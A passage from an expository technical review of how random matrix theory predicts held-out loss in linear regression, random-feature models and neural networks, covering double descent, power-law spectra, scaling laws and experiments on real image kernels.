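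The first of these results holds for every covariance without zero eigenvalues, because κ = 0 and D = d whatever the νᵢ are. A linear change of coordinates can make the inputs uncorrelated, and an unpenalised least-squares fit with enough samples makes the same predictions in either set of coordinates. Correlation does change how long training takes, because with unlimited data the student learns the i-th direction at rate νᵢ. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate how a limited sample spreads each rate into a distribution, which narrows to νᵢ as n grows.

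### The teacher's direction matters

With more dimensions than samples, the loss depends on the teacher's direction. Suppose 500 directions have variance 1.9 and another 500 have variance 0.1, so the average is still 1. The student is fitted to 500 noise-free samples with no penalty. The equation for κ reduces to κ² = 1.9 × 0.1, so κ = 0.44. Each teacher in the next table is scaled so that the labels have variance 1.

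| Teacher | Excess loss before training | Excess loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only in high-variance directions | 1 | 0.11 |
| In a random direction | 1 | 0.22 |
| Only in low-variance directions | 1 | 2.18 |

The training inputs have the same distribution in all three rows, so S has the same spectrum, and that spectrum is therefore no longer enough to predict the loss. In the isotropic case, every fixed teacher had the same average overlap with each eigenvector of S. Here, the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues tend to align with the high-variance directions, and a teacher's overlap with them can be large or small.

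In the last row, training more than doubles the excess loss although the labels contain no noise. The squared length of the student's weight error falls from 10 to 8.1, as it must for any noise-free data set. But the error starts entirely in low-variance directions, where each unit of squared error adds 0.1 to the excess loss. By the end of training, 0.76 of the 8.1 lies in high-variance directions, where each unit adds 1.9. This shift occurs because the student fits part of the low-variance signal with high-variance inputs that happen to correlate with it in the sample.

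For a teacher in a random direction, the noise-free formula simplifies to

final excess loss = r²κ/γ

With equal variances, κ = γ − 1 and this becomes r²(1 − 1/γ), or 0.5 at γ = 2. Unequal variances reduce it to 0.22 in the example, because most of the signal variance then lies in directions that 500 samples are enough to learn.

### Groups of eigenvalues produce steps and several peaks

If the eigenvalues of C form widely separated groups, the student learns one group at a time. Bordelon and Pehlevan study a common case, kernel regression on inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, where the features are polynomials. On the order of Dᵏ of these polynomials have degree k, each with an eigenvalue on the order of D⁻ᵏ. Learning them takes about Dᵏ samples and a training time of about Dᵏ.

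The equation for κ explains why the groups separate. A group with νᵢ far below κ adds its total variance divided by n to the right-hand side, which has the same effect as increasing λ by that amount. The group's signal stays in the labels as extra noise. So while the student learns one group, all groups with smaller variance act as a ridge penalty plus label noise. Within the group it is learning, the problem is the isotropic one from earlier sections.

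For example, suppose 100 directions have variance 1 and 10,000 have variance 0.0001. The first group contributes 1 to the variance of the labels, the second contributes 0.15, and true label noise contributes 0.05. With no penalty, the held-out loss after full training is as follows.

| Samples n | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 0.39 |
| 1000 | 0.21 |
| 5000 | 0.18 |
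| 9000 | 0.48 |
| 10,100 | diverges |
| 20,000 | 0.10 |

The first peak is near n = 100, where the number of samples equals the number of directions in the first group. There the student effectively has a label noise of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.01. The second group supplies this penalty, which keeps the peak finite. At n = 10,100, no directions remain to supply a penalty.

The steps also appear during training. With 20,000 samples, the held-out loss falls from 1.2 to 0.20 by about t = 10, because the student has learned the first group. It stays near 0.20 until t is in the hundreds, then falls again to a final value of 0.10. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that each stage can have its own best stopping time. After that time, the student fits signal from later groups as if it were noise.

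### Samples that do not vary in every direction

Held-out loss can also have more than one peak when samples come from different sources. Suppose three quarters of the samples vary only in the first half of the coordinates, and the remaining quarter only in the second half. The regression then splits into two separate problems, each with d/2 dimensions. The first has 3n/4 samples, so its peak is at γ = 1.5. The second has n/4 samples, so its peak is at γ = 0.5, and there is no peak at γ = 1.

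*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* gives a general rule for Gaussian inputs whose covariances share their eigenvectors. The rule pairs as many samples as possible with directions in which they vary, using each sample and each direction at most once. If at least one largest pairing leaves a direction out, part of the teacher's signal in that direction can remain unlearned. In the example at γ = 1, the samples can cover every direction in the first half but only half of those in the second. A noise peak occurs where part of the pairing has no samples or directions left over.

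The rule depends only on which variances are zero. If every sample has some variance in every direction, the loss diverges only at γ = 1, however unequal the variances are. This agrees with the previous table, where the peak at 100 samples is finite. That peak would become infinite only if the second group's variance shrank to zero while its share of the signal stayed the same.

Zero variances arise in practice when a data set mixes real and synthetic samples, because synthetic data are often less diverse. The paper reports two peaks in the held-out loss when gene-expression measurements are pooled with samples from a generative adversarial network, a model trained to imitate real data.

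### Power-law spectra

The eigenvalues of many natural data sets have no gaps and decline roughly as a power of their rank. Let νᵢ = i^(−(1+α)) with α above zero. (This α is a decay exponent, unrelated to the ratio n/d.) For an unpenalised student with n far below d, the learned directions must add up to n. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

n = ∫ di/(1 + κ i^(1+α)) = c κ^(−1/(1+α)), with c = (π/(1+α)) / sin(π/(1+α))

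and therefore κ = (c/n)^(1+α). Substituting this into r²κ/γ gives, for a teacher in a random direction and noise-free labels,

final excess loss = (r²/d) c^(1+α) n^(−α)

The held-out loss is thus a power law in the number of samples, with an exponent set by the spectrum. Each additional sample lets the student learn roughly one more direction, and the unlearned directions contain a share of the signal that shrinks as n^(−α). For α = 1, the student misses 1.5/n of the signal variance, which is 1.5 per cent with 100 samples and 0.15 per cent with 1000. With isotropic inputs and n far below d, the student misses nearly all of the signal variance.

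The exponent depends on the teacher as well as the spectrum. If the signal variance beyond the i-th direction falls as i^(−θ), the final loss falls as n^(−θ), provided θ is below 2(1 + α). A random teacher has θ = α. With unlimited data, gradient flow has by time t learned the roughly t^(1/(1+α)) directions with νᵢ above about 1/t, so the loss falls as t^(−θ/(1+α)). Bordelon and Pehlevan approximate the full loss as the sum of a power law in n and a power law in t, and point out that researchers have fitted the same form to language model losses.

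Label noise does more harm with power-law inputs than with isotropic ones. When n is far below d, D/n is α/(1 + α), so the absorbed noise is ασ² regardless of n. An isotropic student absorbs σ²/(γ − 1), which goes to zero as γ grows. The difference arises because a power-law student always has some directions with νᵢ close to κ, and it absorbs noise in these directions because it half learns them.

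### Why the Marchenko–Pastur peak returns

Although these results depend heavily on the spectrum, the behaviour near n = d does not. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, approximate the absorbed noise for power-law inputs by

σ² [α + 1/(d/n − 1)]

The second term is exactly the isotropic result, σ²/(γ − 1). For α = 1 and n = 0.9d, the absorbed noise is about 10σ², compared with 9σ² for isotropic inputs. At n = 0.99d, the values are 100σ² and 99σ².

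The equation for κ shows why. As n approaches d from below, the student must learn almost every direction, so κ falls below even the smallest νᵢ. Each term νᵢ/(νᵢ + κ) is then close to 1 − κ/νᵢ, and for the terms to add up to n, the sum of κ/νᵢ must equal d − n. To the same accuracy, D is d − 2(d − n), and

1 − D/n = (d − n)/n

The result no longer depends on the individual νᵢ, only on the number of missing samples. Maloney and colleagues make the same point using the eigenvalues of S. When two of the sizes in the problem become equal, the lower tail of the sample spectrum follows Marchenko–Pastur statistics for any true covariance.

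### A model of repeated attempts

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) applies the power-law student to inference scaling, the improvement from giving a trained model several attempts at each problem. Each example has its own label-noise variance, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Testing draws k fresh labels for an example, and the student succeeds if at least one falls within a fixed distance of its prediction. In language models, the answers vary and the label is fixed, but Levi argues that this difference changes only the constants.

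If the student has learned the average label of every example, its failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−β), where β describes how rare the noisiest examples are. An imperfect student gains less from extra attempts, because when an example's labels hardly vary and the prediction is too far off, a hundred attempts are little better than one. Levi derives an effective exponent equal to the smaller of β and a number inversely proportional to the excess loss. Beyond the peak at n = d, more training data therefore makes the failure rate fall faster with k, until the exponent reaches β.

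Levi tested the prediction on two tasks. The first was training a linear layer on frozen image features, with label noise based on disagreement between human annotators. The second was training a small language model on up to 6,309 solutions that a larger model had written for school mathematics problems. In both, the measured exponent rose with n and then levelled off. This supports the general idea more than the particular formula, since many learners would improve until label variability limited them.

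### Random features add a second ratio

With a random-feature model, we can change the size of the student without changing the teacher. The inputs still have d coordinates, but the student receives only p features, each a fixed random combination of all d coordinates. If A is the p-by-d matrix of random coefficients, the prediction for an input x is w·(Ax), and training changes only w. This resembles a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, although most random-feature models also apply a nonlinear function to each feature.

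The model has two random matrices, the training inputs and A, and two ratios, n/d and p/d. Let m be the smaller of n and p, and M the larger. For isotropic inputs, noise-free labels and m below d, Bordelon and Pehlevan's result for the fully trained student is

final excess loss = r² (1 − m/d)/(1 − m/M)

With 1000 input dimensions, 500 samples and r² = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Features p | Final excess loss |
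|---|---|
| 100 | 1.13 |
| 250 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 3.00 |
| 500 | diverges |
| 600 | 3.00 |
| 1000 | 1.00 |
| 5000 | 0.56 |
| no limit | 0.50 |

The peak is now at p = n instead of n = d. It appears even without label noise, because the part of the teacher that the p features cannot represent acts like label noise. For p < n, the earlier formula for hidden features applies, with a fraction p/d of the signal visible. In this example, every student with fewer features than samples does worse than always predicting zero.

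Averaging can remove the peak. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the average of many students, each with its own random features and training set, has an excess loss of r²(1 − m/d)². At p = n = 500 this is 0.25, although each student alone has infinite expected loss.

### Scaling in samples and features

Maloney and colleagues solve the same kind of model for any input covariance. They wanted to explain why the loss of large language models falls as a power law in either the number of parameters or the amount of data, until the other becomes the bottleneck. Their teacher uses all d coordinates of a hidden input with a power-law spectrum, and d is much larger than n and p. Without a penalty or label noise, and for a teacher in a random direction, their result in the notation used here is

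final excess loss = r² (m/d) κ/(1 − m/M)

where κ solves Σ νᵢ/(νᵢ + κ) = m. For a power law, the numerator is proportional to m^(−α). With far more features than samples, the loss falls as n^(−α). Once samples far outnumber features, it levels off at a height proportional to p^(−α), and only more features can lower it further.

Swapping the number of samples n and the number of features p leaves the formula unchanged. With too few of either, the model cannot learn part of the hidden input space, and the smaller number determines how large that part is. Label noise breaks this symmetry because it is added to each sample's label.

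With the best ridge penalty, the peak at p = n disappears. Maloney and colleagues found no exact formula for this case, but a simple expression fitted their simulations with 6000 hidden dimensions:

loss ∝ (1/n + 1/p)^α

For α = 1 and n = p, doubling only the samples reduces the loss by a quarter, while doubling both samples and features halves it. They conclude that samples and features should grow together, and that double descent matters little for a well-regularised model. They also predict that the power law ends once both n and p exceed d. Beyond that point, the loss is zero if the labels are noise-free, and the remaining loss falls as 1/n if they are noisy.

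The model describes only the end of training, so it cannot explain how loss depends on computation, and its features never adapt to the task. Both limitations matter for language models. The model also does not match results on image data. When Maloney and colleagues passed their synthetic inputs through a further random nonlinear layer, the loss stopped improving once the samples outnumbered the input coordinates, but with images of handwritten sevens and nines, the loss kept falling beyond that point. They suggest that their random linear features discard information that real images retain.

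### A held-out loss that rises without label noise

In *Model, Sample, and Epoch-Wise Descents*, Bodin and Macris (2021) calculated how the training and held-out losses of a nonlinear random-feature student change during gradient flow. Their formulas are exact when the numbers of inputs, samples and features are all large. They used the formulas to show how double and triple descent develop over time, and when stopping early helps.

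Bordelon and Pehlevan's linear version isolates one reason for a rise in held-out loss. Write h = w\* − Aᵀw/p for the difference between the teacher and the student's effective weights on the original inputs, and F for AᵀA/p. With a suitable learning rate, gradient flow gives

dh/dt = −F S h

For isotropic inputs, the excess loss is |h|² and changes at the rate −2h·(FSh). Without random features, F is the identity and the noise-free loss cannot rise, as shown earlier. With random features, F and S are both symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, but their product is generally not symmetric, and h·(FSh) can be negative, which makes the loss rise.

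A case with two input coordinates, one sample and one feature shows how this happens. The training input is (1, 1) and the teacher's weights are (1, 0), so the label is 1. The feature is the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the second, which equals 0.1 on the training input. To fit the label, the student must multiply the feature by 10. This makes its effective weights (10, −9) and raises the excess loss from 1 to 162. The earlier student with access to both coordinates ended with an excess loss of ½.

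The training label is exact and the training loss falls to zero, but the loss on new inputs rises because the student can reduce its training error only by using a feature that the training input barely activates. With many samples and features, such weakly activated features are most common at p = n. There the held-out loss eventually grows as √t, the same rate that label noise produces at γ = 1 in ordinary regression. Bordelon and Pehlevan's simulations show this growth. As the number of features or samples goes to infinity, F or S approaches the identity and the held-out loss no longer rises.

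### Same eigenvalues, different learning

The eigenvalues do not reveal this behaviour. In the two-coordinate example, FS has eigenvalues 0.01 and 0, with eigenvectors (1, −0.9) and (1, −1). These point in almost the same direction, so it takes large multiples of both to make up the initial error:

(1, 0) = 10 × (1, −0.9) − 9 × (1, −1)

At the start of training, the two parts of the error nearly cancel. Gradient flow shrinks the first part at rate 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, so they stop cancelling and the error ends at (−9, 9), even though neither part has grown. A symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues has orthogonal eigenvectors, so the parts of the error along them cannot cancel, and the length of the error can only decrease.

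Bordelon and Pehlevan make the same comparison for large matrices. They take two random projections, P and Q, which keep shares α and β of all directions (α is now a share of dimensions). One system follows dh/dt = −QPh. The other replaces QP with the symmetric product PQP, which has the same eigenvalues. For random starting errors with an average squared length of 1, the final squared lengths are

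QP: |α − β| + b(1 − b)/|α − β|, where b is the larger of α and β

PQP: 1 − min(α, β)

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the first system ends at 2.6 and the second at 0.6. As β approaches 0.5, the first diverges and the second approaches 0.5. Both systems have the same average of exp(−st) over the eigenvalues at every time, so no formula that uses only the spectrum can distinguish them.

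## Do real data sets and trained networks behave this way?

Real inputs are correlated, and a neural network changes its features as it trains. The isotropic model includes neither effect, so researchers have tested its predictions on nonlinear student models, real images and features taken from large networks.

### Nonlinear students with a frozen first layer

Advani and Saxe first tested random-feature students, which train only their output weights. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A teacher network with 15 inputs and 30 ReLU units generated noisy labels with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. They trained students with 1 to 16,326 hidden units on 300 samples, with 50 runs at each size.

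Overtraining, the rise in held-out loss between its minimum and the end of training, was worst near 300 hidden units, where the number of trained weights equals the number of samples. With early stopping, wider students always did better, but with full training, the best student had only about 60 units.

Advani and Saxe also computed the eigenvalues of the hidden-layer covariance, using 100 inputs and 1000 samples. One cluster of 100 eigenvalues lay well away from zero. The others roughly followed a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law, with a gap above zero for 500 hidden units and no gap for 1000. With 2000 units, half of all the eigenvalues were exactly zero and the gap returned. So the law still describes the small eigenvalues, which produce the peak.

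In a test with a 20-unit teacher and 50 samples, the peak appeared even with noise-free labels, as it does in the linear random-feature model. The held-out loss was about the same when Advani and Saxe substituted Gaussian noise of matching variance for the part of the teacher that the features cannot represent.

### Handwritten digits

The same student networks showed a much weaker peak on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Advani and Saxe trained them to tell 7s from 9s, using 1024 images of 784 pixels each. Overtraining was again worst at intermediate widths, as predicted, but two limits of the experiment made the peak less clear and its height impossible to test. Training lasted 5000 steps, compared with at least 75,000 in the synthetic experiments, and the theory predicts that the peak takes a long time to form. The widest student also had 1740 units, only 1.7 times the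 number of samples.

Liao and Couillet (2018), in *The Dynamics of Learning*, obtained a much closer match by calculating whole training curves for a linear classifier. In their model, each input is +μ or −μ, depending on its class, plus Gaussian noise of variance one in every direction. The spectrum is the Marchenko–Pastur law plus, if |μ|² exceeds √γ, one isolated eigenvalue at

1 + γ + |μ|² + γ/|μ|²

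For γ = 1/2 and |μ|² = 4, the isolated eigenvalue is 5.6, well above the upper edge of 2.9. With unlimited data, the error rate would be 2.3 per cent. At γ = 1/2, no stopping time gives an error rate below 3.0 per cent, and full training gives 9.1 per cent. At γ = 1, a fully trained classifier does no better than chance.

Liao and Couillet compared these curves with training runs on MNIST 1s and 7s at γ = 1, using 784 images of 784 pixels each. They first added Gaussian noise to the images, whitened each class (rescaled it so that every direction has variance one), and shifted the class means to +μ and −μ, using means and covariances estimated from all 13,007 images of the two digits. This processing gave the images the identity covariance that the model assumes. Averaged over 100 runs, the training and held-out error rates matched the predictions very closely. The experiment shows that the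 formulas remain accurate when pixel values are not exactly Gaussian, but it does not show that the Marchenko–Pastur law describes unprocessed images.

### What real covariance matrices look like

Unprocessed images have a very different spectrum. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, plot the eigenvalues for CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and for patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A few eigenvalues are very large, and the rest decline roughly as a power of their rank, with no clear boundary between the two groups. All pixels have similar variances, so the wide spread comes from correlations between pixels. The largest eigenvalues belong to smooth patterns that extend across the image. The spread of the image eigenvalues would remain with unlimited data, whereas the spread in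 the Marchenko–Pastur law comes entirely from sampling error.

Features inside trained networks also have slowly declining eigenvalues. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) studied ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. They used the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters as the features of each image. A linear student with these features behaves like the original network when the network's parameters change only slightly. The inner products between the feature vectors form the network's empirical neural tangent kernel.

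The sample eigenvalues of these kernels keep shifting as the number of images grows, so a decay rate estimated from one sample can be badly wrong. Wei and colleagues instead use the average of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues s. If the true eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+α)), this average grows as n^(1+α), so they can estimate α from its growth rate.

Some researchers also use the law for a different purpose, comparing it with the spectra of trained weight matrices to judge how well each layer has trained. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this use has its own bias, because a matrix's ratio of rows to columns alone changes how heavy-tailed its spectrum looks.

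### Predicting held-out loss on real kernels

Wei and colleagues tested whether generalised cross-validation (GCV), which estimates held-out loss from the training loss and the sample eigenvalues, works for ridge regression on these kernels. They used five image data sets: clothing, everyday objects in 10 classes, everyday objects in 100 classes, flowers and food. The network for the clothing images had random weights, and the networks for the other four data sets were pretrained on ImageNet. For each data set they varied the number of samples and the ridge penalty.

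More than 90 per cent of the GCV estimates were within 0.09 of the measured held-out loss, in both absolute and relative terms. The estimates were good even where the training loss was far below the held-out loss, but slightly worse for small penalties. The next table shows how strongly GCV and two rival predictors correlate with the measured loss.

| Data set and network | GCV | Spectrum only | Weight norm |
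|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 (random weights) | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The weight-norm predictor, |w|/√n, appears in many classical bounds on the gap between training and held-out loss. As samples are added, the predictor rises because the norm of the student's weights must keep growing to fit them. The held-out loss falls, so the predictor gets the direction of change wrong.

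Like the isotropic formulas, the spectrum-only predictor assumes that the teacher points in a random direction. Wei and colleagues fitted its r² and σ² to the measured held-out losses. GCV did not have this advantage but still did better on every data set. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss with the best penalty fell as n^(−0.17). GCV predicted n^(−0.19), while the spectrum-only predictor gave n^(−0.01), which is almost no improvement.

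On CIFAR-10, the loss falls faster with the kernel of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet than with the kernel of the same network with random weights, with measured exponents of 0.16 and 0.06. If the teacher pointed in a random direction, the loss would fall as n^(−α) and the random weights would give faster learning, because their α is 0.54 and the pretrained network's is 0.27. Pretraining spreads the variance over more directions, but it also moves much more of the signal into directions with large eigenvalues. When Wei and colleagues included this alignment, they predicted exponents of 0.18 for the pretrained network and 0.07 for random weights.

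### Why some predictions survive and others do not

GCV uses the measured eigenvalues and training errors, so it does not depend on the Marchenko–Pastur shape. It does need the earlier equation for correlated inputs, in which λ(S + λI)⁻¹ behaves like κ(C + κI)⁻¹. Wei and colleagues prove that if a precise version of this equation holds, the error of GCV is at most of order 1/(λ√n), up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. For images, the true covariance C and the teacher are unknown, so they could not check the equation directly. Instead, they checked that measurable quantities agree with each other as the equation requires.

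The count of null directions also holds for any data, but the floor of r²(1 − 1/γ) in the held-out loss requires new inputs to vary as much along these directions as along others. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so γ is about 220. More than 99 per cent of the signal would remain unlearned under the isotropic formula, but regression on the pretrained kernel misclassifies only 6.7 per cent of the test images because most of the null directions hardly affect predictions.

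The sharp peak is fragile because it requires the student to learn as many directions as there are samples. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with echo state networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and mix each number with their previous state through fixed random weights. Training changes only the output weights. If the units are linear, the final state is a sum of past inputs in which each input's contribution shrinks exponentially with its age.

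Suppose the weight on an input falls by 10 per cent with each step. Inputs more than 66 steps old then have weights below one thousandth, so the state varies appreciably in only about 66 directions, however many units the network has. The held-out loss contains the factor 1/(1 − D/n), where D is close to the number of learned directions when the penalty is small. With many more than 66 samples, D stays below n even as units are added.

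In simulations by Moakher and colleagues, students with random projections had a clear peak in held-out loss when features equalled samples, while linear echo state networks had none. The data came from a linear teacher, so the simulations test the mechanism but not its importance in real tasks. The echo state networks' features are only approximately low-rank. In exact arithmetic and without a penalty, even very old inputs would count and the peak could return.

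### When networks change their features

When both layers train, the sample count should be compared with the number of trainable weights rather than the hidden width. Advani and Saxe repeated their experiment with 15 inputs and 300 samples, this time training all the weights. Each hidden unit has 15 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so the number of weights reaches 300 at about 19 hidden units. Overtraining was worst at that width rather than at 300 hidden units.

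The held-out loss at the peak also appeared to level off instead of growing without limit. With early stopping, very large networks still did well, including one with 34,430 hidden units, while with full training about five hidden units worked best. The peak is hard to locate in the corresponding MNIST runs because, with 784 pixels, each hidden unit has 785 weights, so 1024 weights would fall between one and two units.

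Wei and colleagues measured how much less accurate a fixed kernel is than fine-tuning, which continues to train all the parameters of the pretrained network. The table gives the percentage of test images each method misclassified.

| Data set | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 33.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
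| Food-101 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 33.7 |

The fixed kernel performs much closer to fine-tuning than a linear student on the last layer's outputs does, but fine-tuning is still better on all four data sets. GCV predicts the kernel student's loss, but not the remaining gap between it and fine-tuning. The kernel also uses features that the network learned from ImageNet, and the linear theory does not explain how the network learned them.

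Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate the beginning of that process exactly. Let K be the n-by-n matrix of inner products between training inputs, divided by d, and y the list of labels. In a very wide deep linear network with random weights, the features in every layer have the same matrix K. One gradient step of size η changes the matrix for layer ℓ to

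K + [η²ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/(6n²)] K y yᵀ K

The added term strengthens a single direction that depends on the labels. It is 5 times as strong in the second layer as in the first, and 385 times as strong in the tenth.

Ridge regression on the new features gives the old ridge predictions multiplied by a constant c ≥ 1. For isotropic inputs with fewer samples than dimensions, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that no combination of step size and penalty beats ordinary ridge with its best penalty. Tuned ridge already shrinks the weights by the right amount, so enlarging them cannot help.

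The step can help if one input direction has extra variance and the teacher has a large component along it. A penalty strong enough to suppress noise elsewhere also shrinks the signal in this direction, and multiplying by c restores it. For γ = 5 and an extra variance of 10, the step provably beats tuned ridge when the teacher's squared component in that direction is between 0.13 and 0.48 times σ². The formulas for the held-out loss use the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law and agree with simulations that use 5000 inputs and 1000 samples. The result covers only one step in a linear network, so it does not show what longer training or nonlinear units would add.

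### Do separately trained networks agree?

Umar and Laio asked how similar two networks become when they learn from the same teacher but from separate training sets. For two-layer linear networks, the law predicts the correlation between the weight directions that the two students learn:

γ below 1: r²/(r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ))

γ above 1: (r²/γ)/(r² + σ²γ/(γ − 1))

In the running example, the correlation is 0.83 at γ = 1/2, zero at γ = 1 and 0.36 at γ = 2. At γ = 1, each student's weights are almost entirely fitted noise, which differs between the training sets.

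Umar and Laio's proof assumes that the two sample covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors, which is false for independent samples. The formulas are still correct, because we can derive them without this assumption. For γ below 1, each student's weights average to the teacher's, so the expected inner product of the two students' weight vectors is r². Dividing by the expected squared length of each vector, r² plus the absorbed noise, gives the first formula. For γ above 1, each student recovers on average 1/γ of the teacher, and the same calculation gives the second. Simulations with 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and independent training sets also match the formulas.

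There is no formula for nonlinear networks, so Umar and Laio measured how well the closeness of two inputs in one network's hidden layer predicts their closeness in another's. Pairs of ReLU networks with 200 inputs and 20 hidden units agreed least near n = 4000, the number of first-layer weights, but their agreement did not fall to zero and their held-out loss stayed finite. Pairs of convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 showed the same dip near the interpolation threshold, and random label errors lowered their agreement at all sample sizes. These experiments support the shape of the predicted curve but not its values.

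Agreement between students is also a poor guide to accuracy. If r² doubles from 1 to 2 at γ = 2, with σ² still 0.2, the correlation between the linear students rises from 0.36 to 0.42, but their excess loss also rises, from 0.7 to 1.2.

Maillard and Goldt make a similar point about generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had found that two diffusion models trained on separate sets of faces produce nearly the same image from the same random starting point, provided each set is large enough. (Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step.) To explain this, Maillard and Goldt analyse a linear model that turns a random vector z into S^(1/2)z. If the inputs are nearly isotropic, the overlap between the outputs of two such models is

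(average of √s over the Marchenko–Pastur law)²

An overlap of 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. The formula gives 0.44 at γ = 2, 0.72 at γ = 1 and 0.87 at γ = 1/2. The overlap changes smoothly through γ = 1 because it depends on √s rather than 1/s, which becomes very large for small eigenvalues. Copying of training examples fades with far fewer samples. In high dimensions, the overlap between an output and the most similar training example is about √(2 ln n/n), or 0.30 for 100 samples and 0.04 for 10,000.

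Two models can agree closely and still miss the main pattern in the data. Suppose one direction has variance 1 + β and all the others have variance 1. The leading eigenvector of S correlates with this direction only if γ is below β². For β = 1/2, that requires more than four samples per dimension, but the two models' outputs already have an overlap of 0.87 at two samples per dimension. The overlap depends on an average over the spectrum, which a single direction among d barely affects.

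On CelebA, the smooth patterns with large eigenvalues made both the outputs and the leading eigenvectors agree after relatively few images. Maillard and Goldt therefore split each image into waves of different frequencies and rescaled every frequency to the same variance. Agreement between the leading eigenvectors then rose sharply at a particular sample size, both for linear models and for images from diffusion models. When they randomised the positions of the waves, which removes correlations between frequencies but keeps the power-law spectrum, the linear models no longer showed this rise. These experiments support the distinction between agreeing on outputs and finding the main pattern, but they do not test the Marchenko–Pastur formula for the overlap, which assumes nearly isotropic inputs.
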